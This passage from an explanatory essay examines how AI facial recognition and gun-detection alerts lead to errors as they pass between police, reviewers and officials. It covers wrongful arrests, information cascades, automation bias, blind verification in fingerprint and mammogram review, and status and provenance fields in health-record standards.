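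West Fargo shared the lead with Fargo's detectives. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the detectives "assumed wrongly" that the lead also rested on a search of the surveillance photos. He pointed out that the photo on a fake ID doesn't have to show the person who uses it. Even a perfect match would therefore not have placed Lipps at the bank. The detectives also assumed that the same ID had been used in their own case, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*.

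| Who | What they had | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| West Fargo police | A match with the photo on a fake ID | A potential suspect, but too little evidence to charge anyone in their own case |
| A Fargo detective | The lead, the bank video, and Lipps's licence and social media photos | A suspect |
| A prosecutor and a judge | The case that Fargo police had put together | Probable cause for an arrest |
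| US Marshals | A warrant | A person to arrest |

The marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent more than five months in custody. Fargo police first interviewed her in December, and the case against her was dismissed on Christmas Eve.

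The match alone doesn't explain how long Lipps was in jail. A probation matter in Tennessee came first, and FindLaw reports that she contested her transfer to North Dakota. Fargo police say nobody told them she had arrived at the county jail. Lipps sued for $10 million in September 2026. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case.

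### The belief that someone else has checked

Fargo's detectives relied on a search that West Fargo had never made. When Chief Zibolski acknowledged that his department had overlooked steps, he pointed to a later check, saying the case "still went to the state's attorney's office and was reviewed", according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026).

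Such trust is most dangerous when later reviewers see only what earlier ones chose to pass on. Suppose a detective, a prosecutor and a judge would each notice a bad match 80% of the time if they saw all the evidence. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if the prosecutor and judge see only a statement that police have identified the suspect, they can't detect a bad match, so all three miss it whenever the detective does, which is 20% of the time.

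Such statements are common. Police near St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin over an assault on a security guard. The complaint against him said only that he "has been identified", without explaining how. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer's warrant application left out that the probe image was poor and that a search of licence-plate records indicated the suspect's cars had not been in the county around the time of the crime. If this is true, the judge who signed the warrant could not have weighed either fact.

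### Copying a decision without its reasons

People can also reach the wrong conclusion when they think carefully about what others have done. In an *information cascade*, people see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them, and eventually follow those decisions even when their own evidence points the other way. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out this idea.

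Suppose an object in a picture is equally likely to be a gun or a phone. A principal, a school officer and a dispatcher each look at the picture, and each would be right 70% of the time.

1. The principal thinks it is a gun and calls the officer.
2. The officer thinks it is a phone, but infers from the call that the principal saw a gun. The two impressions cancel out, leaving a 50% chance of a gun. The officer, who could go either way, calls the dispatcher.
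3. The dispatcher also thinks it is a phone, but knows that two people have passed the report on.

The dispatcher doesn't know that the officer was torn. If torn officers pass on half of such reports, the chance that both calls happen is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%, when there is a gun and 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%, when there isn't. The two calls make the odds of a gun about 3 to 1. The dispatcher's own impression lowers them to 1.3 to 1, a 57% chance, so the dispatcher sends the police.

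Two of the three people thought the object was a phone. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have put the chance of a gun at 30%. Each person in the example drew a sensible conclusion from what they knew.

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) produced cascades among students who guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Unlike those students, who could announce only their guesses, police officers can separate what they see themselves from what others have told them. In the example, saying "The principal thinks it's a gun, but to me it looks like a phone" would have been enough to stop the cascade.

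### One piece of evidence counted twice

*Circular reporting* occurs when one report arrives by several routes and people count it as several independent reports. Curveball's roughly 100 reports on Iraq were all one man's story. In the file on Williams, the match and the consultant's identification both came from the same dark video, though they looked like two separate pieces of evidence.

A line-up can repeat the software's mistake even when the witness was at the scene. The software selects a face because it resembles the culprit's, so an innocent person it selects is likely to look familiar to the witness too. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Washington Post that witnesses are "of course" going to pick that person.

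Suppose, for illustration, that a lead has a 10% chance of being right and that a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only 5% of the time, a pick raises the chance that police have the right person to about 57%. If the suspect looks so much like the culprit that the witness would pick them 50% of the time even if they were innocent, a pick raises it to only about 12%. A detective who assumes the 5% rate in the second case will be much too confident that the suspect is guilty.

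In Gatlin's case, the police influenced the witness as well. The software had matched him to a blurred picture of a man wearing a hood and a surgical mask. Eight months after the assault, officers showed photos to the injured guard, who had told them that he remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to another man. A detective asked him to imagine the two remaining men in stocking caps, and he changed his choice to Gatlin. His choice at least partly reflected the officers' belief rather than his own memory. A judge later barred the identification from court, and prosecutors dropped the charges. By then Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

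Evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face is more useful. Phone records or an alibi could have contradicted the match, while showing someone another photo of the same face mostly tests the resemblance again.

### Trusting the machine over one's own eyes

The errors so far could also happen if a human had made the first guess. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, is specific to machines. In a 2012 experiment that the Washington Post describes, fingerprint examiners compared prints with a computer's list of candidates. They were more likely to declare a false match with a candidate near the top of the list.

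In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign breast scans to standard categories of cancer risk, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
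|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who were looking directly at the evidence, were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A reviewer's signature on an AI alert is therefore weaker support than it seems if the reviewer saw the AI's answer first.

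People don't always defer to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. The radiologists also made the mistake behind circular reporting, because they treated the AI's predictions and their own judgement as independent when both came from the same scan. Whether people trust a tool too much or too little seems to depend on the task and on how the tool presents its answer, so an organisation needs to test its own reviewers.

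A careful look can still go wrong, as it did in the Williams case. The examiner testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and described his lips, cheeks and eyes in detail. She had plainly studied the picture, but finding similarities added little evidence because the software had already selected faces for their similarity.

### What police departments changed

Detroit adopted a policy in 2019 that described a facial recognition match as an investigative lead and, in capital letters, not a "positive identification", according to a letter by the ACLU of Maryland. In February 2023, Detroit officers still arrested the wrong suspect, Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in another case that began partly with facial recognition.

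The settlement with Williams goes further. Under the terms attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), officers may not request a warrant based only on a match, or only on a match and a line-up. They need additional, independent evidence. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign each lead. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, police also need independent evidence before holding a line-up.

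Another rule deals with lost information. Detectives must attach the lead report to any warrant request for a person it names. The report has to contain:

- the probe image, both in its original form and with any enhancements
- anything about the image that makes a match less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face
- the date of the matching photo, and how many other photos of that person the database holds
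- a warning that the result is always false if the suspect isn't in the database.

The third item could have exposed a weakness in the Williams case, where the software matched an old licence photo but not the current one. With this report, a judge no longer has to rely on a detective's summary. Detroit also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between 2017 and August 2023. That audit can show how common the problem was, but not whether the new rules work.

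Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), officers may no longer use searches by other police agencies, which rules out West Fargo's system. They should submit all the probe images from an incident, and a supervisor must check for independent evidence before a case goes to prosecutors. Officers must record who performed the search and how many leads it produced. Unlike Detroit's policy, Fargo's doesn't require them to record flaws in the image, so a prosecutor could still receive a weak match without knowing why it is weak.

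Courts may push departments in the same direction. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had wrongly arrested for cheque fraud, continue his lawsuit against a detective. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw good reason to think police would not have obtained the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not reached a final judgment.

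Woodruff was less successful. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that a judge called her arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not immediately known of evidence that would have cleared her. The facts of the two cases differ, but the second ruling points to an awkward incentive, because an officer who never receives the doubts about a match may be easier to defend in court than one who receives them and leaves them out.

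### When acting on a doubtful alert is right

People who act on weak alerts have a good argument on their side. Missing a gun in a school could cost lives, while most needless responses cost far less. Write *F* for the cost of a needless response, *M* for the cost of a missed threat and *p* for the chance that the threat is real. On average, responding costs (1 − *p*)*F* and doing nothing costs *pM*. Responding is therefore better when

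*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed threat is 200 times as bad as a needless response, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. In the opening example, 9 of the 1,909 dismissed alerts were real, which is also about 0.5%. Responding to all of them would cause 1,900*F* of harm through needless responses, and ignoring them would cause 1,800*F* through missed guns, so the two options are almost equally good. Someone who thought a missed gun was 250 times as bad as a needless response would be right to respond even to an alert that a trained reviewer had rejected.

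This argument doesn't depend on misunderstanding the alert, and it is the best defence of a principal who reports an alert that staff have dismissed, as happened at Kenwood. But it assumes that every response does the same harm. If there is no gun, a phone call to a coach who can see the student does almost no harm, while an armed search can traumatise a student or end in a shooting. The table keeps the harm of a missed gun at 200 and uses invented values for the harm of three responses.

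| Response | Cost if there is no gun | Worth it, compared with doing nothing, above |
|---|---|---|
| Check another camera or call someone nearby | 1 | 0.5% |
| Send an officer to talk to the student | 10 | 4.8% |
| Approach with guns drawn | 100 | 33% |

On these numbers, a dismissed alert barely justifies a phone call. An unreviewed alert has an 8% chance of being true, which is enough to justify sending an officer to talk. Only a confirmed alert, at 63%, is likely enough to be true to justify drawn guns.

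Even that is too favorable to drawing guns, because the alternative is rarely to do nothing. Suppose an officer who approaches calmly would prevent 80% of the harm from a real gun, and officers with guns drawn would prevent all of it. Drawing guns then prevents 40 more units of harm if there is a gun and causes 90 more if there isn't. It is worth doing only if the probability of a gun is above 90/130, or 69%, which is higher than the confirmed alert's 63%. The threshold would fall if a calm approach prevented much less of the harm, so the result depends on police experience as well as on the alert.

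A quick check also changes the probability. If a second camera provided independent evidence as strong as the first reviewer's verdict, a sighting of a gun would raise the probability that a dismissed alert is real from 0.5% to about 8%, enough to send an officer. A gunman won't wait for the check, which is a strong reason to send officers immediately and check while they drive, provided someone tells them the alert is unconfirmed. It is a weaker reason to decide before they arrive that they will draw their guns.

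The formula also doesn't account for who is harmed by each mistake. An official who ignores an alert about a real gun may lose their career, while a needless search mostly harms the student. Decision-makers may therefore underestimate *F* without noticing.

The argument from urgency hardly applies to the facial recognition cases. Police arrested Williams 15 months after the theft and Gatlin eight months after the assault, so a few more days of investigation would have done little harm. An error was also much more harmful relative to waiting. If jailing an innocent person is as bad as leaving a watch thief free, police need at least a 50% probability that the suspect is guilty to justify an arrest. Detroit's former police chief, quoted in Williams's complaint, estimated that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone.

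### When producing the score is the decision

Makers of alert systems usually say that their software only advises and that people decide. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar argument on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends that score to lenders. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

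EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

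The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, people would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made. Someone facing police over an AI alert could have the same trouble, because the officers can explain what they did but not how the software company's system produced the alert.

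The ruling does not ban scores, and automated decisions remain lawful if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The ruling also does not apply directly to the arrests described here, because it has no force in the United States and, even in the EU, police investigations come under a separate law with its own rule on automated decisions. A gun alert also differs from a credit score because it concerns an object in a picture and may not identify anyone.

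The court's test is still useful because it depends on what recipients do with a score, not what its maker calls it. By that standard, the label "investigative lead only" is weak evidence that people are making the decision if officers arrest nearly everyone the software names, and so is adding a reviewer who approves every result. The best evidence is a record of how often people reject the software's results.

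## Whether the next reviewer should see the earlier verdict

A low rejection rate is hard to interpret when reviewers can see each other's verdicts. If the second reviewer nearly always agrees with the first, both may be good at the job, or the second may be copying the first. Hiding the earlier verdict deprives the second reviewer of evidence, but a reviewer who has seen it may no longer judge the alert independently.

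### What copying does to a second review

The reviewer in the opening example wrongly dismisses 5% of true alerts. If a second reviewer has the same error rate and judges independently, both dismiss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of true alerts. If the second reviewer instead adopts the first verdict in half the cases and judges independently in the rest, both dismiss 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 2.6%, of true alerts. The second reviewer then catches just under half of the first reviewer's wrong dismissals instead of 95%.

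Copying also changes what the person acting on an alert can conclude from two verdicts. The table uses the 180 true and 2,000 false alerts from the opening example and assumes that each reviewer, when judging independently, correctly classifies 95% of the true alerts and 95% of the false ones.

| Verdicts | Share true if the reviewers are independent | Share true if the second copies half the time |
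|---|---|---|
| Both confirm | 97% | 76% |
| They disagree | 8% | 8% |
| Both dismiss | 0.025% | 0.25% |

A police officer who hears "two reviewers confirmed it" can't tell whether the second reviewer had seen the first verdict. An alert's provenance should therefore include this information. The psychologist Itiel Dror warns in *Biased and Biasing* (2025) that successive checks in the justice system are often not independent.

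Hiding the verdict doesn't make reviewers fully independent, because they still look at the same picture. Suppose 10% of true alerts show the gun so poorly that each reviewer dismisses 41% of them, and 1% of the rest. Each reviewer still dismisses 5% of true alerts overall, but two reviewers who never communicate will both dismiss about 1.7% of them. A second camera would help more with the poor pictures than a second reviewer would.

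### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police sent the FBI a digital image of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. The FBI's computer returned 20 candidates from its criminal file, and an examiner matched the print to the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed.

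On April 13, Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI's examiners did not ask why before repeating two days later that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and he spent 14 days in custody. An expert appointed by the court also matched the print to him, but Spanish police then identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as its source.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examined a fingerprint verification by someone who knew that a colleague had already made an identification. Several outside experts thought this knowledge had tainted his check, but the inspector general did not find enough evidence to conclude that it had. The verifier was a retired examiner on contract who did not depend on the first examiner for work, and he had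 waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. But he declined to be interviewed and had left no notes on his reasoning. The unit chief, who was not required to verify the match and had not done a full examination, admitted that his high regard for both colleagues had biased his own review.

The inspector general gave weight to the court's expert, who had no reason to fear contradicting an FBI colleague. This is a good argument against social pressure as the cause, but a weaker one against expectation, because the court had appointed him to review a match the FBI had already made. The prints were also unusually alike. Ten of the points that examiners used to identify Mayfield later helped others identify Daoud, so four experts might have made the same mistake even if they had worked separately.

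The unit chief also told investigators that he had not had to resolve a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The inspector general thought this could mean either that first examiners were careful or that verification was catching few errors. The lack of disputes is even less reassuring because the rules at the time let examiners choose their own verifier and, if a verifier declined to confirm a match, let a supervisor pick another without recording the refusal.

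### Experiments on fingerprint examiners

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested how much context can change an expert's judgement. Their five fingerprint examiners had an average of 17 years' experience, and each had judged that a pair of prints matched in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague showed each examiner the same pair again, but said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point that year but didn't know that this was the test.

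Only one examiner still called the prints a match. Three said they definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts, who did not have the background story, had confirmed that all five pairs were matches. The researchers had told all five examiners to ignore the story, so telling a reviewer to disregard an earlier verdict may have little effect.

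Because the experiment tested only five examiners, the true share who would change their minds could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Nobody re-examined their old prints without the story, so some examiners might have changed their minds anyway. The story was much stronger than a normal verdict because it concerned one of the best-known errors in the field. The experiment is still a warning about dismissals, since the false story led three experts to reject true matches.

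A later experiment, described in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* (Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, 2013), used ordinary verdicts. Examiners decided whether a crime-scene print was good enough to compare with others. Those who knew that a colleague had called it unsuitable were more likely to call it unsuitable too, but knowing that a colleague had called it suitable had no such effect.

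### Double reading of mammograms

Breast cancer screening offers much larger numbers. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides. Some centres hide the first decision from the second reader, whose screen shows only "Entered".

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using data on 1,119,191 women. The table gives its estimates for women attending screening for the first time.

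| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, decision hidden | Second reader recalls, decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Second readers seem to have copied some recalls. The rise from 69.8% to 74.7% would result if they gave up about one in six of their disagreements. That is much less than the copying in half of cases assumed above. At one in six, the two gun reviewers would both wrongly dismiss about 1% of true alerts, still four times the rate if they judged independently.

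They do not seem to have copied decisions against recall. If they had done so at the same rate, the last figure in the table would have been about 1.95%. This is the opposite of the fingerprint result, possibly because people copy whichever verdict feels more dangerous to overrule. A reader who overrules a recall may miss a cancer, while an examiner who uses a print that a colleague rejected may accuse the wrong person. If that explanation is right, gun reviewers would be more likely to copy a confirmation, but nobody has tested that on them.

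When the second reader could not see the first reader's decision, 22.1% of the women finally recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% when the decision was visible. The share of cancers caught was almost the same. Other differences between centres may partly explain the higher figure, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women at centres that hid decisions.

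Cooper and colleagues also summarise a Dutch study with a different result. When the first decision was hidden, the share of cancers caught rose from 75.5% to 83.1%, while false alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. In that programme, one reader's decision to recall a woman was enough, so copying a recall could not change the outcome. If hiding the decision caused the improvement, second readers who could see it must have been copying decisions *against* recall. The results from the two countries therefore conflict on whether wrong dismissals spread.

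Even a separate second reading adds false alarms. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, examined 99,013 screens. The second reader found 82 cancers that the first had missed, raising the total from 616 to 698, but also caused 530 more false alarms. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader alone.

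### When software gives the first opinion

An AI system's answer can sway a reviewer in the same way as a colleague's verdict, as the experiment with 27 radiologists showed.

The order could matter for faces too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a culprit's face with three possible matches. They judged a face as more similar when they believed the software had scored it higher, although the scores were random. All three candidates were innocent, but 74% of participants in this task picked one. The scores didn't necessarily cause all those errors, because people might have picked someone without them.

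An early verdict can also help when it is correct. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), 195 people watched short videos of someone walking down a corridor and then decided whether a photo showed the same person. Before seeing some of the photos, they read that the faces matched. When this was true, participants were more accurate, more confident and faster. People who were better at recognising faces were influenced too.

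These experiments show that information seen first affects judgement, but they don't measure how much reviewers would gain by seeing it afterwards. A practical reason to ask the human first is that it records what the reviewer thought without help. A school district could then compare that record with the detector's score and with what was in the picture. The reviewer of a gun alert will always know that the detector reacted to something, but doesn't need to know that it reported 90%.

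### The cost of wrong dismissals

People usually discover a wrong confirmation when police arrive and find something harmless, such as a bag of crisps. They may never discover a wrong dismissal unless somebody gets hurt, so reviewers learn little from it. A wrong dismissal also gives everyone who sees it later a reason not to check the alert themselves.

In the opening example, 9 of the 1,909 dismissed alerts were for real guns. A second reviewer who checked all the dismissed alerts independently would catch eight or nine of the guns and raise about 95 false alarms. A reviewer who copied the earlier dismissal half the time would catch only about four. Eleven false alarms per gun is a small burden if each leads only to someone checking another camera.

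A case at OpenAI shows how much can depend on a decision not to pass on an alert. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers. According to OpenAI's letter to a Canadian minister, the reviewers considered whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence, and that some recommended calling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

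On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The owner had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI did not detect until police released the killer's name.

The company banned the account, so the reviewers had not dismissed the alert as false, but the person behind the account was still dangerous and could open another. The police did not receive the alert or learn that some reviewers had found it serious. Nobody can know whether they would have prevented the shooting with that information. Other people who write about violence may never intend any, and reporting them all would expose many harmless users to police attention.

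Hiding verdicts from reviewers would not have solved this problem, because the employees did disagree and the leaders apparently knew it. English breast screening has a rule that disagreements go to someone else for a decision. A company could similarly send split verdicts on possible violence to an outside specialist. OpenAI changed its criteria instead, and by late February it said that under its new policy it would have sent the messages to the police, according to *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

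### Judging first, then seeing the verdict

As a compromise between hiding verdicts and passing them on, the second reviewer can judge the alert before seeing the earlier verdict, then read it and record any disagreement or change of mind. Whoever decides on action sees both verdicts from the start.

Forensic scientists use a related method called *linear sequential unmasking*, which reveals information in a fixed order. A fingerprint examiner describes the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. This addresses an error the inspector general found in the Mayfield case, where the first examiner began to "find" details in the Madrid print that Mayfield's print had suggested to him. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version, in which experts start with the evidence itself and then receive other relevant information, beginning with the most objective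 and least biasing.

A strict order could stop people from correcting honest oversights. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues describe Dror's solution, which lets examiners revise their first analysis if they document and justify the changes. They may reinterpret details they had marked as ambiguous, but not those they had marked as clear.

For gun alerts, the same principle means separating facts from opinions. The second reviewer can see "Camera 13 is offline" first, because it is useful and doesn't suggest an answer. Both "Probably a phone" and an old dismissal of an alert about the same student's umbrella should wait until the reviewer has looked.

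The FBI's fingerprint laboratory adopted something close to this compromise after the Mayfield case, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). For cases that rest on a single print, it introduced *blind verification*, in which the verifier doesn't know the first result. A supervisor picks a verifier from another team, who gets an unmarked photograph. The laboratory also sends some prints that the first examiner had not matched to anyone, so verifiers can't assume there is a match. Examiners told investigators that they could not guess the first result.

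If the two examiners disagree, they exchange notes and discuss the print, and managers step in if they still disagree. The laboratory must record every such dispute in the case file, including those the examiners resolve themselves. If they agree on an identification, another blind verification follows.

All the examiners interviewed for the 2011 review had been involved in at least a few disagreements, and they said they felt free to disagree. Earlier, the unit's chief had never had to resolve a disagreement. But the examiners were describing their own laboratory, and the review did not measure whether the new rules reduced errors.

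The FBI's version was weakest at the last step, because its reports to the agencies that had sent in the prints did not mention resolved disagreements. Prosecutors could learn of them from the full case file, which the FBI promised to hand over whenever a lawyer requested the report, but a detective who read only the report would see one confident answer.

Two reviewers can check a gun alert at the same time, each without seeing the other's answer. This method therefore needs more staff but not necessarily more time, which is the main objection to using it for gun alerts. If one reviewer answers first, the police and the principal should get that verdict immediately, marked "second review pending", because only the other reviewer has a reason to wait for it.

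## Messages and records that keep the information attached

A verdict marked "second review pending" goes out of date as soon as the second reviewer answers. The designers of an alert system therefore have to choose between sending a copy of the alert, which keeps the status it had when it was sent, and sending a link to one live record, which shows everyone the current status.

### Copies and live records

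A principal can read a copy of an alert in a text message without logging in, even when the school's network is down, and the message preserves what the principal knew at the time. But a copy can go out of date. Suppose a reviewer dismisses an alert after 2 minutes, and the recipients first look at their phones at random times over 20 minutes. With copies, 90% of them would read "not yet reviewed" after the alert had been dismissed. A link to the current record would prevent this.

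The other 10% would open the live record before the verdict and correctly see "not yet reviewed". They wouldn't see the verdict unless they opened the record again, so they would need a second message. The live record can log who opened it and when, so if 2 of 15 recipients opened the alert before it was dismissed, safety staff know which two to phone.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) draws a similar contrast for teams of AI programs. In a pipeline, an error can contaminate every later step, whereas a shared system can contain the error if it preserves provenance and status labels.

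A link helps only people who follow it, and fewer than half did in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues on probability words. A screenshot of a live record doesn't update when the record changes. The safest arrangement is probably a short message that gives the status and the time and links to everything else.

Organisations that can't share a database can send numbered versions instead. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a standard format for exchanging information about cyber-attacks, gives every version of an item the same ID and the time of its latest change. Software that receives two versions must treat the newer one as current, but it will keep using the old one if the newer one never arrives. This is a good reason to give each copy an expiry time.

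### What the record should contain

The examples below come from the invented school district.

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system detected | "Object resembling a gun" | A relay changes it to "person with a weapon" |
| Probability and where it comes from | "9 of the last 109 unreviewed alerts here were true" | People read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance |
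| Evidence | Clip, camera, detector version and cut-off | Later recipients can only trust the sender |
| Time | "Detected 10:02, last changed 10:05" | An old message looks current |
| Every verdict, with its author and reason | "Reviewer 2, who had not seen the first verdict: phone, visible in the next frame" | A dismissal disappears, or a copied verdict looks independent |
| Current status | "Dismissed" | Readers have to work out the outcome from a list of verdicts |
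| Expiry | "Check again after 10:15" | An alert that everyone has forgotten still looks active |
| Permitted actions | "Principal: for information only" | Recipients act alone or wait for each other |

The second field needs a *reference class*, the group of past cases the probability comes from. Reviewing an alert moves it into a different group. In the opening example, 8% of unreviewed alerts were true, but 0.5% of dismissed ones were. A record that showed "dismissed" beside the original 8% would overstate the chance of a gun by a factor of more than 15.

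The history should also show each handoff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data to the final action and its effects, with one entry for every handoff between AI agents. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes a team that already does something like this by hand. The team saves the output of its speech-recognition software separately, with its own provenance, before passing it to the next AI tool. If a drug name is wrong in the final note, someone can check whether the error came from the speech-recognition software or the next tool.

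The last field matters because a recorded verdict doesn't always stop the next step. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that blocks what follows. The Kenwood cancellation blocked only the district's own call to the police.

### Status codes in health records

Hospitals have worked on this problem for years because they constantly exchange results that may later change. One standard they use is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which the standards organisation HL7 maintains. HL7's *Diagnostic Report Status* includes these codes.

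| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Preliminary | Verified early results are available, but some results are not final |
| Final | The report is complete and an authorised person has verified it |
| Amended | Someone has changed the report since it became final |
| Corrected | A kind of amendment that fixes an error |
| Entered in error | The hospital has withdrawn the report, which should never have existed |

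A separate code, "appended", means that someone added to a final report without changing the existing content. A doctor who sent a patient home based on the first version can ignore many additions but needs to read a correction immediately.

FHIR's status codes fit AI alerts poorly. "Preliminary" implies that somebody has verified the result, so it would be misleading for an unreviewed alert. The broader code "partial" is closer, since it allows unverified data. "Cancelled" could cause confusion, because in FHIR it means that nobody started or completed the test, whereas Baltimore County uses the word for an alert that staff have rejected. "Entered in error" is also wrong for a dismissed alert, because the detector did raise it.

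FHIR handles allergies better by giving the verdict its own field, with the values unconfirmed, confirmed, refuted and entered in error. A simplified entry looks like this:

```
record type:          AllergyIntolerance
substance:            penicillin
verification status:  refuted
```

Staff who use this field can keep a disproved allergy on the record. If they deleted it, the next nurse might enter it again. But software that ignores the third line will show the patient as allergic to penicillin.

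HL7's *Conformance Rules*, from version 4 of the standard, which version 5 has since replaced, call such fields *modifiers*. Software can't safely ignore a modifier because it may change the meaning of the rest of the record. A blood test without the patient's name is nearly useless, but nothing in it is false. If the software ignores "entered in error", the reader will believe in a test that never took place. By the same reasoning, a gun alert is incomplete without its camera number, but it misleads the reader if someone dismissed it and the record doesn't show that.

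Programs that use the data must understand its modifiers, and they may refuse records they can't handle. HL7 exempts programs that only move whole records unchanged, but copying part of a record to show a person counts as use. If school alerts followed this rule, a program that turned the full record into a text message would first have to check whether the alert had been dismissed.

When a receiving program doesn't recognise a modifier, its options under HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG* include showing only the readable text and sending the record to a person. The text therefore has to include the warning too. When a laboratory withdraws a report, HL7 tells it to change the status code and replace the text with a sentence such as "This report has been withdrawn".

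Real systems don't always follow these rules. Health Intersections' *#FHIR Implementers Safety Checklist* (2016) says that faulty retraction is a well-known cause of safety failures, for instance when a report has been filed under the wrong patient. HL7 itself warns that following the standard doesn't guarantee patient safety.

### Recording what the AI did and who checked it

HL7 is also developing rules for data that AI has produced or changed. The working version of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires a label on every such record, even if AI changed only one part of it. The label doesn't show how much the AI did or whether a clinician reviewed the result. That information belongs in a separate provenance record, which might look like this in simplified form:

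```
about:     Observation 1234
author:    AI system, version 2.1
verifier:  Dr Lee
inputs:    patient summary, earlier blood test
```

This second record is optional. A doctor who finds the label but no provenance knows that AI was involved, but can't tell whether a colleague has checked its work. Alerts should prioritize the record of human review over the AI label. Everyone who receives a gun alert from Omnilert already knows that software raised it, but they need to know whether a person has confirmed or rejected it. HL7 has also added a way to record how certain the AI was.

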